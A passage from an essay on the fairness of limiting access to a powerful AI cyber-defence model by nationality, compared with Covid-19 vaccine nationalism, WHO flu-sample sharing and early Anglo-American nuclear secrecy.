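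Harriet Rees, a government adviser, told Seers for *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that only a very small number of banks in Britain had access in mid-July, most of them the British arms of American lenders. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, waited longer. Anthropic offered it access around the start of June, but the two were still negotiating the conditions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, five months after the April launch, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI had given the agency GPT-6 Astra within about a week of releasing it.

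### A neutral test with unequal results

Much of this pattern would have appeared even if Anthropic had ignored nationality. Anyone trying to protect as many people as possible would start with Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, because phones, offices and servers worldwide run their software. Anthropic applied roughly this test in June, when it estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

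Counting people in this way favours global suppliers and large countries. The operator of Portugal's electricity grid would fall far short of that figure, because an attack that shut down the grid would affect about 10 million people, although each Portuguese household would suffer as much as an American one. While places are few, it is reasonable to give them to the organisations that can protect the most people. Once there are enough places for large American companies that protect only their own customers, Portugal can fairly complain if its grid operator is still excluded.

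The choice of banks is harder to explain than the choice of software makers. A large bank runs much of its own software, so a repair at JPMorganChase mainly protects that bank and its customers. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, lists the banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system, including HSBC, BNP Paribas and all three Japanese banks that appealed to Bessent. Yet banks in the euro area had no access in May, when, according to Insurance Journal, large American banks were hurrying to fix scores of weaknesses the model had found.

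European lawyers call this kind of result indirect discrimination, meaning that a rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage without mentioning it. Such a rule can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. Choosing the makers of common software would easily pass that test. Choosing American banks might pass it for the first few weeks, when Anthropic needed partners it already knew and could hold to a contract in American courts. It is difficult to justify the same choice in July for that reason.

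US officials reportedly had a different concern, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without hampering the government's own use of the model. A real shortage would have been a reason to serve Americans first, but an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

Security is a better reason for limiting the number of users, since each new one adds another way for the model to leak. Lowenkron and Anderson reported that a small group from a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, when most authorised users were American. Anthropic therefore had good grounds to check how carefully each organisation would guard the model, but not to favour an American bank over an equally careful British one.

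In banking, Project Glasswing came to work much like a restriction based on a company's home country, though it did not begin as a nationality limit. In July, a British engineer at an American bank in London might have been using the model while an American engineer at a British bank there was still waiting for it.

### Who was protected

The repairs reached many more people than the model did. According to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and those fixes protected people in Lagos as well as Los Angeles. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use. It found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, that could have let a criminal run a perfect copy of a bank's website. The library's developers have since fixed the flaw.

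An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Two countries have the same 100 serious flaws, and attackers find half of those left unfixed. The country with the model fixes 60% of its flaws, and the one without it fixes 20%. In the last row of the table, 70 of the flaws are in common software, and fixes to that software by the country with the model reach everyone.

| Country (all figures invented) | Flaws left unfixed | Flaws exploited |
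|---|---|---|
| Has the model | 40 | 20 |
| Excluded, and receives no fixes | 80 | 40 |
| Excluded, but receives fixes for common software | 52 | 26 |

In the last case, shared fixes remove 42 of the 70 common flaws, leaving 28. The excluded country fixes only 6 of its other 30 flaws by itself, leaving 24. Attackers then find half of the remaining 52. The shared fixes keep 14 flaws from being exploited, and giving the country the model as well would protect only 6 more. Sharing fixes can therefore matter more than sharing the model.

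How far this holds depends on how much software the countries have in common. If only 20 of the 100 flaws were in common software, shared fixes would reduce the excluded country's figure from 40 to 36. A bank with decades of its own code has a smaller share of its software in common with others than a household with a laptop and two phones does, so Europe's banks had a stronger claim to the model itself than most Europeans did.

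The number of flaws attackers can exploit also depends on how fast people install the fixes. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank warned in the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (2026) that Mythos can work backwards from a published fix to the flaw it repairs, and turn that flaw into an attack within hours. Each fix then endangers anyone slow to install it. Suppose that the excluded country installs only half of the 42 fixes for common software in time, and that attackers can exploit every flaw whose fix a country has received but not installed. The 21 uninstalled fixes raise the excluded country's total from 26 exploitable flaws to 47.

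That is exactly as bad as if nobody had ever had the model. In that world there would have been only 14 fixes for common software, and the same slow country would have missed 7 of them and also faced the 40 flaws that attackers found for themselves. If it installed fewer than half of the fixes, those made elsewhere would leave it worse off. Sharing fixes properly therefore includes helping people install them, especially where many phones are too old to receive updates.

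In practice, the programme ran into trouble earlier, when open-source developers had to fix the flaws it found. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, whose developers had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some developers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down. Giving the model to another hundred banks would have done little to help these projects, which needed more of programmers' time. In August Anthropic announced a fund of $35 million in usage credits to help open-source developers fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

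Many of those developers are not American. AI Village, a group of security researchers, made this point in *On Fable and Export Controls*, its protest against the June order. If a volunteer in Brno maintains code that runs in American hospitals, keeping her from a good tool endangers the hospitals too.

Excluded organisations had weaker substitutes. Anthropic's customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. They were able to work this fast largely because they were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. Elderson told banks to search for weaknesses with the AI tools they already had and to fix even minor ones at once. These figures count flaws, not attacks, so they can't show how many foreign organisations were harmed by not having Mythos. They do suggest that exclusion was a real disadvantage for a bank but far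 from a disaster.

### Imposing a risk on people who did not choose it

A customer of a German bank might complain that nobody asked her whether such a model should exist. Anthropic can answer that it did not create most of the danger she faces. In June it expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards. AI attacks were also already cheap. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, at about £65 for a full attempt.

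This is a good defence of holding the model back while software is repaired, but a weaker defence of having built it. Every company can point to its rivals in the same way, and the competition between them leaves defenders less time. Anthropic also added risks of its own, such as the leak on the first day and the fixes that reveal flaws to attackers.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with imposing a risk when no harm follows. John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that imposing a risk can wrong people by taking away their safe options. If someone sets traps in a field, walkers can no longer cross it safely, whether or not anyone steps in one. Similarly, a bank that has to take a service offline because it no longer trusts the software has lost something before anyone attacks it. But every driver also makes the streets a little less safe, and few people think all driving is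 wrong. Oberdiek therefore needs a way to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and he draws on T. M. Scanlon's theory to do this.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if it breaks rules for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. To reasonably reject a rule, a person has to show that it burdens her more than the alternatives would burden anyone else. Small benefits to millions of people therefore can't add up to outweigh one person's grave loss. The theory has difficulty with risk because it is unclear whether a person's complaint should depend on how badly things could turn out for her or on her chances beforehand.

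Johann Frick defends the second answer in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a permanent limp. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full protection and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will probably die. Frick prefers the second vaccine because beforehand it is the better bet for every child, although a child who dies has a far stronger complaint than one who limps, which seems to favour the first. In his book, Scanlon leans the other way and gives a possible victim's loss its full weight even when the loss is unlikely.

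On Frick's test, the German customer can't reasonably reject Project Glasswing as a whole. Her prospects were better with it than if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone in April or locked it away, because the repairs to common software reached her too. But she can compare it with a programme that included German banks. If places were scarce, including her bank would have hurt some American customer about as much as it helped her, and neither would have had the stronger claim. But if Anthropic was right that computing power was no obstacle, and her bank could guard the model, nobody would have lost much by including it, so she has a good complaint about its exclusion.

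Frick's approach also has a drawback, because it can approve a policy under which somebody will almost certainly die, as long as nobody knows who. Under Scanlon's approach, a patient who might die when hackers shut down a small hospital has a complaint as strong as if her death were certain. This makes it harder to justify leaving small hospitals until last.

### Consent without a veto

All these tests depend on whether people would have good reason to object. The German customer's complaint was instead about consent, since nobody had asked. A surgeon gets a patient's consent by explaining the operation and letting her refuse. Nobody outside the programme consented to Mythos in this sense. Using the internet does not amount to accepting its risks when people have little choice about using it. David Hume made a similar argument about governments in 1748. He argued that a man carried onto a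 ship while asleep does not accept the captain's authority just by declining to jump into the sea. Someone whose employer will pay her wages only into a bank account has little more choice about relying on the internet.

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if asked under fair conditions. Ronald Dworkin objected that an imaginary agreement binds nobody and that its only value lies in the reasons people would have for agreeing. Scanlon and Frick's accounts can help judge whether those reasons justified a decision, but not whether anyone authorised it. Doctors rely on hypothetical consent to treat an unconscious patient, but not when the patient is awake and can be asked. Foreign governments and central banks could be asked in April 2026, and several were already talking to Anthropic.

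Democratic consent differs because it can bind people who voted against a decision, provided they had a fair share in making it. Americans had only a weak claim to have given this consent, since no law specified who should receive the model from Anthropic. Foreigners had no such claim, although by late April another country's officials were helping to decide how well foreign banks could defend themselves.

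Robert Goodin, who derived special duties to compatriots from general duties to everyone, took up this problem in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A country can't settle by voting who should have a vote, because someone has to choose the voters first. Goodin argues that the best principle is to give a vote to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Since nobody knows whom a decision will affect until an option wins, he extends this to everyone any available option might affect, which on most questions means almost everybody in the world.

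Nozick had already offered a counterexample to this kind of principle. If four men propose to the same woman, her choice will change all their lives, but it would be absurd to let them vote on it. The example works because she disappoints the men she turns down but does not endanger them, and because whom she marries is her decision. A company that builds a tool able to break into hospitals can't claim that it endangers no one or that the decision is its alone. The principle that everyone affected should have a voice is therefore more convincing for decisions that expose people to serious danger.

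A second objection is that requiring each person's consent would give everyone a veto. One Russian intelligence officer could have stopped Anthropic from repairing OpenBSD. Such a veto would not keep people safe, because the flaw would remain. This rules out requiring unanimous consent, but Goodin asks for a vote, which need not be unanimous. A more practical problem with his proposal is that there is no world electorate, and nobody could have assembled one in the weeks that mattered. Goodin accepts that second-best arrangements, such as compensation for outsiders, may be necessary. Governments can also consent on their people's behalf by treaty, as many have done over nuclear weapons.

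### Notice, compensation and representation

Giving people notice is the easiest substitute for getting their consent. Anthropic warned publicly in April that dangerous models were coming, and it privately told developers about flaws in their own products. For many flaws that nobody had yet fixed, it published only cryptographic hashes, codes that reveal nothing now but can later prove what it knew. A bank excluded from the release therefore knew that a threat was coming, but not where to look. The secrecy was sensible because the details would have helped attackers, but it meant that notice could not replace access.

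Compensation after an attack would work badly, because a victim could seldom prove which model the attacker had used, and no payment can bring back a patient who died while a hospital's computers were down. It is better to pay for protection in advance. The $4 million that Anthropic gave to open-source security organisations in April and its August fund both did this on a small scale, because everyone can use the repaired code. The $100 million in free use was much larger, but it went to organisations that already had the model.

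Representation would have been the best substitute in Europe. Adding ENISA in April would have required only one more place in a programme of about 50, and the agency could have passed warnings to national authorities on behalf of some 450 million people. Instead, European officials held four or five meetings with Anthropic and flew to San Francisco, and 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to demand access. In August, EU obligations for the riskiest general-purpose models became enforceable. The Commission has not said whether the pressure mattered. ENISA still did not have the newest version in September, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. A country such as Kenya, with a much smaller market and no comparable regulator, would have had far less bargaining power.

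In June, RUSI asked who sets such tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what people who are excluded can do about it. Anthropic answered much of this in October, when it moved its Glasswing partners into a programme with public rules. *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, which offer the same models with fewer restrictions at each step up. An independent researcher can apply for the first tier with a passport or another official photo ID, which Anthropic uses to confirm her identity. She should hear within two days, and if Anthropic refuses her, she can reapply after a week. She still needs to live somewhere that Anthropic serves.

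This is vetted access, and it is much fairer than the unexplained choices of April. But Anthropic judges repeat applications itself, so an applicant has no independent appeal. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the highest tier, which covers the riskiest tests on systems such as power grids and bank transfers. A Portuguese company that wants to test its country's grid at that level has to satisfy US officials who don't answer to Portuguese voters, and the published rules give Portugal's government no part in the decision.

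## Covid-19 vaccines and flu virus samples

In 2021 governments had to decide how many Covid-19 vaccine doses to keep for people at home while people abroad were dying without them. Philosophers and doctors worked on that question in more detail than anyone yet has for AI, and some specified when a state should stop putting its own people first. An older dispute over flu virus samples concerns what a country may expect in return when foreigners make a valuable product from something it supplied.

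### Who got the doses

*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 1 October 2021 high-income and upper-middle-income countries had given more than 100 doses per 100 people. Lower-middle-income countries had given slightly more than 40, and low-income countries 3.6. Low-income countries had 8% of the world's population but had used less than 1% of the doses.

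COVAX, a scheme co-led by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the vaccine alliance Gavi, was supposed to prevent this. It planned to supply countries in proportion to their populations until each could vaccinate 20% of its people. But it started short of money and could not compete with richer countries for contracts, according to The Japan Times (2021). By May 2021 it had delivered only 4% of the doses used worldwide, according to the US National Academies.

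COVAX also depended heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021, as infections rose in India, the government held back exports, though officials denied imposing a ban. Fortune (2021) reported that Gavi's head, Seth Berkley, had expected about 90 million doses from the institute in March and April but now foresaw far fewer. The institute's agreement with Gavi (2021) included funds to expand production, so India was putting its own people first with doses that other countries had helped to pay for.

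The European Union began requiring permission for vaccine exports at the end of January 2021, and in March Italy used the new power to stop 250,000 doses from going to Australia. The United States relied on its supply contracts instead. *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) describes how a 1950 law let the government sign "priority-rated" contracts, which suppliers had to fulfil before their other orders. Foreign manufacturers that ran short of materials blamed these contracts. Bown and Bollyky (2021) argue that the contracts were a response to global shortages and not the cause of them, but that the contracts' opaque terms let critics assume the worst.

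### How many deaths wider sharing would have prevented

Epidemiologists have used models to estimate what would have happened if countries had shared more vaccine in 2021. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, simulated the spread of the virus in 185 countries and territories. Because many countries record only a fraction of deaths, they fitted the simulation to each country's excess deaths (deaths above those expected in a normal year). Then they ran it again with different amounts of vaccine. They estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year, of which only about 180,000 were in low-income countries.

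*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method for 152 countries but kept the global vaccine supply fixed. Gozzi and colleagues modelled 20 poorer countries in more detail.

| Study | Imagined change | Where the doses come from | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | Countries in COVAX's aid programme fully vaccinate at least 20% of eligible people | Extra supply | 156,900 |
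| Watson and colleagues | Every country fully vaccinates at least 40% | Extra supply | 599,300 |
| Moore and colleagues | The world pools all doses from January 2021 | Other countries | 1.3 million |
| Gozzi and colleagues | 20 poorer countries vaccinate at the American rate | Extra supply | 54 to 94% of each country's deaths |
| Gozzi and colleagues | The same countries start when the US did, with no more doses | Earlier delivery | 6 to 50% of each country's deaths |

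Only Moore and colleagues modelled taking doses away from some countries to give to others, so their study is the most useful for judging national priority. Under full sharing, deaths fell by 39% in low-income countries but rose by 22% in high-income ones, assuming that people there behaved as they actually did. The figure of 1.3 million is net of those extra deaths. A high-income country's government that pooled all its doses would have saved more lives than it lost, but more of its own people would have died.

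Timing is one reason why moving doses between countries saves more people than adding doses. Watson and colleagues enlarged each country's actual vaccination campaign, which often started late, whereas Moore and colleagues shared doses from the first day. Moore and colleagues also assumed that new variants appear as total infections rise, so that fewer infections would have delayed the more contagious Delta variant. This is the shakiest part of the model, since a dangerous variant can arise in a single patient. The assumption matters even more in their most hopeful scenario, where rich countries make up for having fewer vaccines by keeping restrictions for longer. The world's death rate then falls from 133 to 84 per 100,000, or about 3.6 million fewer deaths.

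All the models also assume that health workers could have delivered the doses and that people would have accepted them, which was not true everywhere. The exact totals are therefore unreliable, but the general finding that earlier sharing would have saved many lives is hard to dispute.

The models also show that distributing doses equally per person differs from distributing them by need. Watson and colleagues estimated that 10,000 doses prevented about 46 deaths in high-income countries and 26 in low-income ones, partly because rich countries had better vaccines. Rich countries also have a larger share of old people, who were much more likely to die of Covid-19. When Moore and colleagues took age into account, the ideal amount of sharing fell but was still far more than took place.

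### How long may a state keep its doses?

Full national priority means that a government vaccinates everyone at home who wants it before sending any doses abroad. A radical cosmopolitan thinks that borders should make no difference to who gets a life-saving medicine. COVAX's formula offered every country doses for the same percentage of its population, which looked cosmopolitan, but cosmopolitans could also object to it. In *This Is the Wrong Way to Distribute Badly Needed Vaccines*, Emanuel and Persad (2021) complained that it gave too little to countries in desperate need while supplying others that had few cases or could not use the doses.

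Emanuel, Buchanan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism*, propose a "fair priority for residents" framework. It lets a government keep some doses for its residents, but only as many as it needs "to maintain a noncrisis level of mortality" while also taking reasonable public health measures. Their "flu-risk standard" sets that level at the mortality of "a bad influenza season". They chose flu because societies already live with it. Governments try to reduce flu deaths, but they don't close schools or declare an emergency over them. Under the framework, once Covid-19 is no worse than a bad flu season, a government has to help reduce deaths elsewhere.

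Cécile Fabre, an Oxford philosopher and co-author, explains in Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part One, with Cécile Fabre* (2021) that the count includes people who die of other illnesses because Covid-19 patients have filled the hospitals. It leaves out long-term disability and other harms because the group wanted a single measure, and death is the worst harm and the only one that is always irreversible.

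Fabre and her co-authors support the framework for different reasons. Some of them think that living under the same government creates a bond that justifies some favouritism. Fabre has never shared that intuition. If she had to choose between saving a French person and a Colombian from a burning building, she would regard their lives as strictly equal. She accepts the framework as a second-best principle, because a government that sent vaccines abroad while its own people died in large numbers would lose their trust, and with it much of its ability to run public services. Her position is close to Robert Goodin's view that states are a convenient way of dividing duties everyone owes to everyone. A fairly radical cosmopolitan can therefore accept some national priority without believing that compatriots matter more.

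### The flu standard in the United States and India

In Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part Four, with Ezekiel J. Emanuel* (2021), Emanuel, the article's lead author, puts the standard for the United States at 36,000 to 60,000 deaths in a flu season, or about 100 to 150 a day. He calls this a "not-bad" season, but the article refers to a bad one, so the threshold is less exact than it sounds.

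More than 3,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid-19 in January 2021. The number fell to a little over 200 in early July, then rose to about 2,000 in September because of the Delta variant. If Emanuel's range is taken literally, the United States never got down to the threshold that year. But flu deaths are concentrated in winter, and 60,000 deaths spread over five months come to about 400 a day. The country was below that figure for roughly six weeks, from mid-June to the end of July.

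The condition about public health measures makes the standard stricter. In May 2021 American health officials told vaccinated people that they could stop wearing masks in most places. A government that drops reasonable precautions can't use the resulting deaths as a reason to keep vaccines. A government also can't justify keeping doses that nobody at home will take. By September most of the Americans dying of Covid were unvaccinated, although they could have had a free dose at any pharmacy. Keeping more vaccine in the country would not have saved people who refused it. So under the framework, even during the Delta wave, the United States had little reason to hold more than it needed for willing patients. It had even less reason to hold the AstraZeneca doses, which American regulators never authorised. In April the government had agreed to give away up to 60 million of them.

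On this reading, the American duty to share began around June, when the government promised to donate 80 million doses and buy 500 million more for poorer countries. But most of the benefit of sharing came from doing it earlier. Moore and colleagues also modelled a rule under which each country starts to share once it has vaccinated its over-65s, and this kept much of the gain from full sharing. Waiting until everyone over 40 was vaccinated lost most of that gain. About 100 million doses would have covered nearly all older Americans, and the country had given that many by mid-March. Had the oldest gone first, it could have started sharing then, three months earlier than the flu standard required, when more than 1,000 people a day were still dying.

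Someone who shares Fabre's intuition about the burning building should find this consequence of the compromise uncomfortable. Her answer about trust is partly persuasive here, because few governments could have exported vaccines at 1,000 deaths a day and won the next election. But that means the flu standard reflects the limit of what voters will tolerate as much as what foreigners deserve.

India is a harder case. Scaled to India's population, Emanuel's range is roughly 400 to 650 deaths a day. India was reporting about 250 when it held back exports in late March, so on a literal reading it should have kept shipping. But by mid-May it was reporting more than 4,000, and the true number was probably far higher. A government that can see a wave coming surely does not have to wait for the deaths before it acts. The length of the halt is harder to defend, because reported deaths had fallen to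 around 300 a day by September but deliveries to COVAX resumed only in late November. Emanuel objects to the sympathy India received for doing what people condemned in America and Europe, and he thinks the ethical question is the same in each case. The framework does apply equally to all of them, though India's claim in May was much stronger than America's in July.

### Objections to the flu standard

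A country that developed a vaccine, or whose taxpayers funded it, may feel it has earned the right to keep it. Emanuel, Buchanan and colleagues reject both arguments. Fabre points out that vaccine research is international and that Britain's health service relies on foreign staff whom other countries trained. She also doubts that wealth should decide who lives. Most people would be appalled if a hospital gave a liver to the patient who could pay instead of the one who needed it more. Besides, a country that paid for a vaccine already gets something in return under the framework, since it receives doses first until its emergency ends.

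Governments also had reasons to vaccinate people who were unlikely to die. *How Can We Prevent a Resurgence of Vaccine Nationalism?* lists unemployment, hunger and children dropping out of school among the harms of Covid restrictions. Fabre replies that wearing masks and keeping a distance are not burdensome enough to justify leaving another country in crisis. She is right about masks, but a second year of closed schools is a much heavier burden. Whether a government must accept that burden depends on what counts as a "reasonable" measure, and the flu comparison cannot settle that question.

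Other writers give more weight to membership. Before any Covid-19 vaccine was licensed, Ferguson and Caplan (2020) argued in *Love thy neighbour?* that limited national partiality is part of justice. They accept that all human beings are equally deserving. But as *Global Interdependence, Just Vaccine Allocation, and Compensatory Justice* summarises their view, belonging to a community also creates special duties, such as gratitude and reparation, which duties to humanity do not automatically outweigh. On this view, membership could still matter after deaths fall to the level of flu. For example, a government might keep some doses to protect its children from long illness, even though few of them would die.

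However, duties of gratitude also extend to foreigners. Volunteers in South Africa, Brazil and Argentina took part in the trials that showed the vaccines worked, and their countries then waited behind richer ones for supplies. If gratitude justifies favouring a fellow citizen who paid taxes, it must also count in favour of a Brazilian who took the risk of testing a new vaccine.

Lie and Miller (2021), in *Allocating a COVID-19 Vaccine*, start from what governments can carry out. They think a state may put its citizens and residents first, but that vaccine nationalism without a properly funded global effort is unethical and likely to backfire. This view and the fair priority framework would often lead to the same policy. But the framework specifies when priority ends, so outsiders can check whether a government has gone past that point, while a government can much more easily stretch "limited"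 partiality that has no number attached.

### Why residence counted more than citizenship

Almost all of this debate concerns residents. Under the framework, a French professor in Oxford has the same claim to a British dose as her British neighbour, and so does someone living in Britain illegally. In 2021 the British authorities reassured people living there illegally that they could register with a doctor and get vaccinated without risking deportation. The American government also offered vaccines regardless of immigration status. Eligibility usually depended on residence, though some countries restricted vaccination to their own citizens, as Fabre told Carnegie Council, and others, including China, vaccinated some of their citizens abroad.

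Governments had a selfish reason to vaccinate foreign residents, since a virus can pass from an unvaccinated foreigner to a citizen as easily as between two citizens. Fairness was another reason, because foreign residents paid taxes, obeyed the lockdowns and often did jobs in hospitals and warehouses that exposed them to infection. And if national priority is a way of dividing the work of looking after the world's people, each government should look after those who live where it runs the clinics, because no other government can easily reach them.

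This makes the American order of June 2026 harder to defend. In 2021, a French engineer living in San Francisco could get a scarce American vaccine dose that an American could otherwise have had. Five years later, the same government barred her from an AI model, even though her using it would not have stopped her American colleagues from using it too. Priority for one's own people cannot explain the difference, because residents like her were usually counted among them during the pandemic. Only a security reason could justify treating her worse than her American colleagues.

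A rule based on residence still excluded most foreigners, such as a nurse in Malawi, but it gave a government no reason to treat people within its territory differently by nationality.

### Indonesia's flu samples

Flu viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. For decades countries sent theirs to WHO-affiliated laboratories, which passed suitable strains to manufacturers for free. Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country when it learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. The world's factories could make only a few hundred million doses of flu vaccine a year, and rich countries had reserved much of that output in advance. Indonesia was helping to make a vaccine it was unlikely to get. In early 2007 it stopped sharing samples.

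Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, demanded that countries supplying viruses control how others used them and share in the results. Critics replied that Indonesia was endangering everyone. If H5N1 had begun to spread easily between people there, other countries might have noticed weeks late and had no matching vaccine.

Both sides had a point. Indonesia's complaint was about what it received in return for its contribution, and a rich country in the same position could have made it too. But withholding samples endangered people such as Vietnamese farmers and Egyptian children, who had no more influence over the vaccine companies than Indonesians did. Withholding was also nearly the only leverage Indonesia had. It did lead to negotiations, which counts against the view that poor countries should have relied on persuasion.

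The result was WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. Countries agreed to share samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, and the laboratories and companies that receive them sign contracts. A vaccine maker has to choose at least two commitments from a list. It can donate at least 10% of the pandemic vaccine it produces to WHO, reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices, provide antiviral drugs on similar terms, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the laboratory network also pay half of its running costs, a contribution originally set at about $28 million a year.

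These commitments apply to vaccines as they leave the factory, which matters because leftover doses arrive late. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, most donated doses reached poorer countries after the worst had passed. There has been no flu pandemic since, so the contracts are untested. A government could still forbid a company on its territory to export vaccines, as India's example suggests, and the company's contract with WHO would do little to stop it.

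### The pandemic agreement and its missing annex

The 2011 framework did not cover coronaviruses. In May 2025 WHO's members adopted a broader pandemic agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. Article 12 sets out a system for sharing dangerous pathogens, their genetic sequences and the resulting benefits. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to offer WHO 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they make them. They would donate at least 10% of their production and offer the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices.

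Governments left the details to an annex, and the agreement opens for signature only after they adopt that annex, according to PAHO, WHO's office for the Americas. They missed the May 2026 deadline, and Reuters reported that this cast doubt on when the treaty could take effect. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*, reported that developing countries insist on legally binding contracts, signed when someone gets access to a pathogen or its sequence. The timing matters to them because a laboratory that has downloaded a sequence no longer needs the country that supplied it.

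*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases should take part, and whether to exclude flu viruses. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (News.at, 2026). Governments now aim to have the annex ready for WHO's assembly in May 2027, according to *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026). After that, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

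The United States will probably not be one of them, since its withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026. It had already stopped sending seasonal flu data to WHO's surveillance platforms in February 2025, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen (2025). Indonesia withheld its samples to get a better bargain for countries like itself, but it is harder to see what the American government wanted in exchange for its data.

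### Scarce doses and shared computers

Only one person can use a dose of vaccine, but any number of people can use the same AI model if there are enough chips to run it. Even when chips are scarce, the same chip can process an American hospital's question at noon and a Kenyan hospital's a minute later. Priority for compatriots is therefore a reason to serve them first when the system is busy, but rarely a reason to refuse everyone else.

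Staff time for vetting new users can be scarcer, and a version of the flu standard could work here. A government might reserve early places for its own hospitals and power companies until their risk of a serious cyberattack had fallen back to the level people lived with before such models existed. Suppose attacks used to shut down five hospitals a year, and new AI tools threatened to raise this to 40. The government could insist on priority until the expected number was close to five again, and would then have to let foreign hospitals in. It would also have to take reasonable precautions, as in a pandemic. For example, an American bank that had not installed the security patches it already had could not cite its own weakness to keep a Portuguese bank waiting.

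A vaccinated American is no worse off when a Kenyan is vaccinated too, and is slightly safer because the virus has fewer people to spread through. Patching foreign computers has a similar effect, since criminals use hacked machines in one country to attack another. But America can keep a technological lead over China only while China has less, so there is no point at which America has enough and can start to share. Pursuing such a lead is therefore a different aim from meeting one's own people's needs. Arguments about vaccines cannot show that it is wrong, but the case for putting compatriots first in medicine does not support it.

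Vaccines also pose no danger to their donors. Nobody needed to check a Russian pensioner's intentions before vaccinating him, so the fair priority framework has no security exception. It doesn't cover whether to give a hostile state an AI model that can be used to attack computers.

The virus samples are a better comparison for dangerous models, because a laboratory could misuse the samples or accidentally release them. Supari suggested that foreign scientists might use Indonesia's samples to make weapons. The 2011 framework uses a form of vetted access rather than a list of trusted nationalities. Samples move through laboratories that meet WHO's conditions and have accepted rules for handling them.

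### What contributors to AI can ask for

Like Indonesia, the people whose writing and data work go into AI models have a claim to some return, but their bargaining position is weaker. Vaccine makers kept needing new samples from Indonesia, whereas a company that has copied a country's newspapers and websites can keep using the copies. Genetic sequences can also be reused once copied, which explains why developing countries want the contract signed before anyone gets access to them. It is too late to do that for most of the writing already used to train AI.

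Contributions to an AI model are also harder to trace. The Australian company could name the strain behind its vaccine, but no developer can say how much of a model's skill comes from Indonesian text. The 2011 framework suggests a way around this because it doesn't require anyone to price each sample. Companies that use the shared system owe a fixed share of what they make, and WHO distributes it according to need. An AI developer could similarly reserve a share of its computing capacity, free or at low prices, for clinics, schools and researchers in poorer countries.

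Few developers have a commercial reason to agree to this unless contributors can withhold something the developers still need. Data workers in Kenya could refuse new contracts until the terms improve, but a company could move the work to the Philippines. Indonesia had a strain of virus that nobody else could supply, and it still took four years to get a deal.

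## The nuclear treaty's bargain between unequal states

In 1946 Britain had a complaint much like Indonesia's. British research had helped start the American atomic bomb project, and British scientists had worked on it, but Congress then made it a crime to share the results with Britain. In 1968 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union sponsored a treaty that denies nuclear weapons to most states, and nearly all of those states have joined it.

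### An ally cut off

Britain was the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb, according to Andrew Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. Two refugee physicists in Birmingham had worked out in 1940 that a moderate amount of enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. But wartime Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers to make it, so Britain and the United States pooled their work under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Each promised not to use the bomb without the other's consent. In September 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat, unless both countries agreed to end it.

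Roosevelt told nobody in his government about the 1944 promise, and Congress learned of the Quebec terms only in 1947. By then it had passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, known as the McMahon Act. The Act barred any exchange of information with other nations, even about industrial uses of atomic energy, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Inside the United States, the Act allowed vetted access, with the FBI investigating each person's "character, associations, and loyalty", but Britain had no comparable way to qualify.

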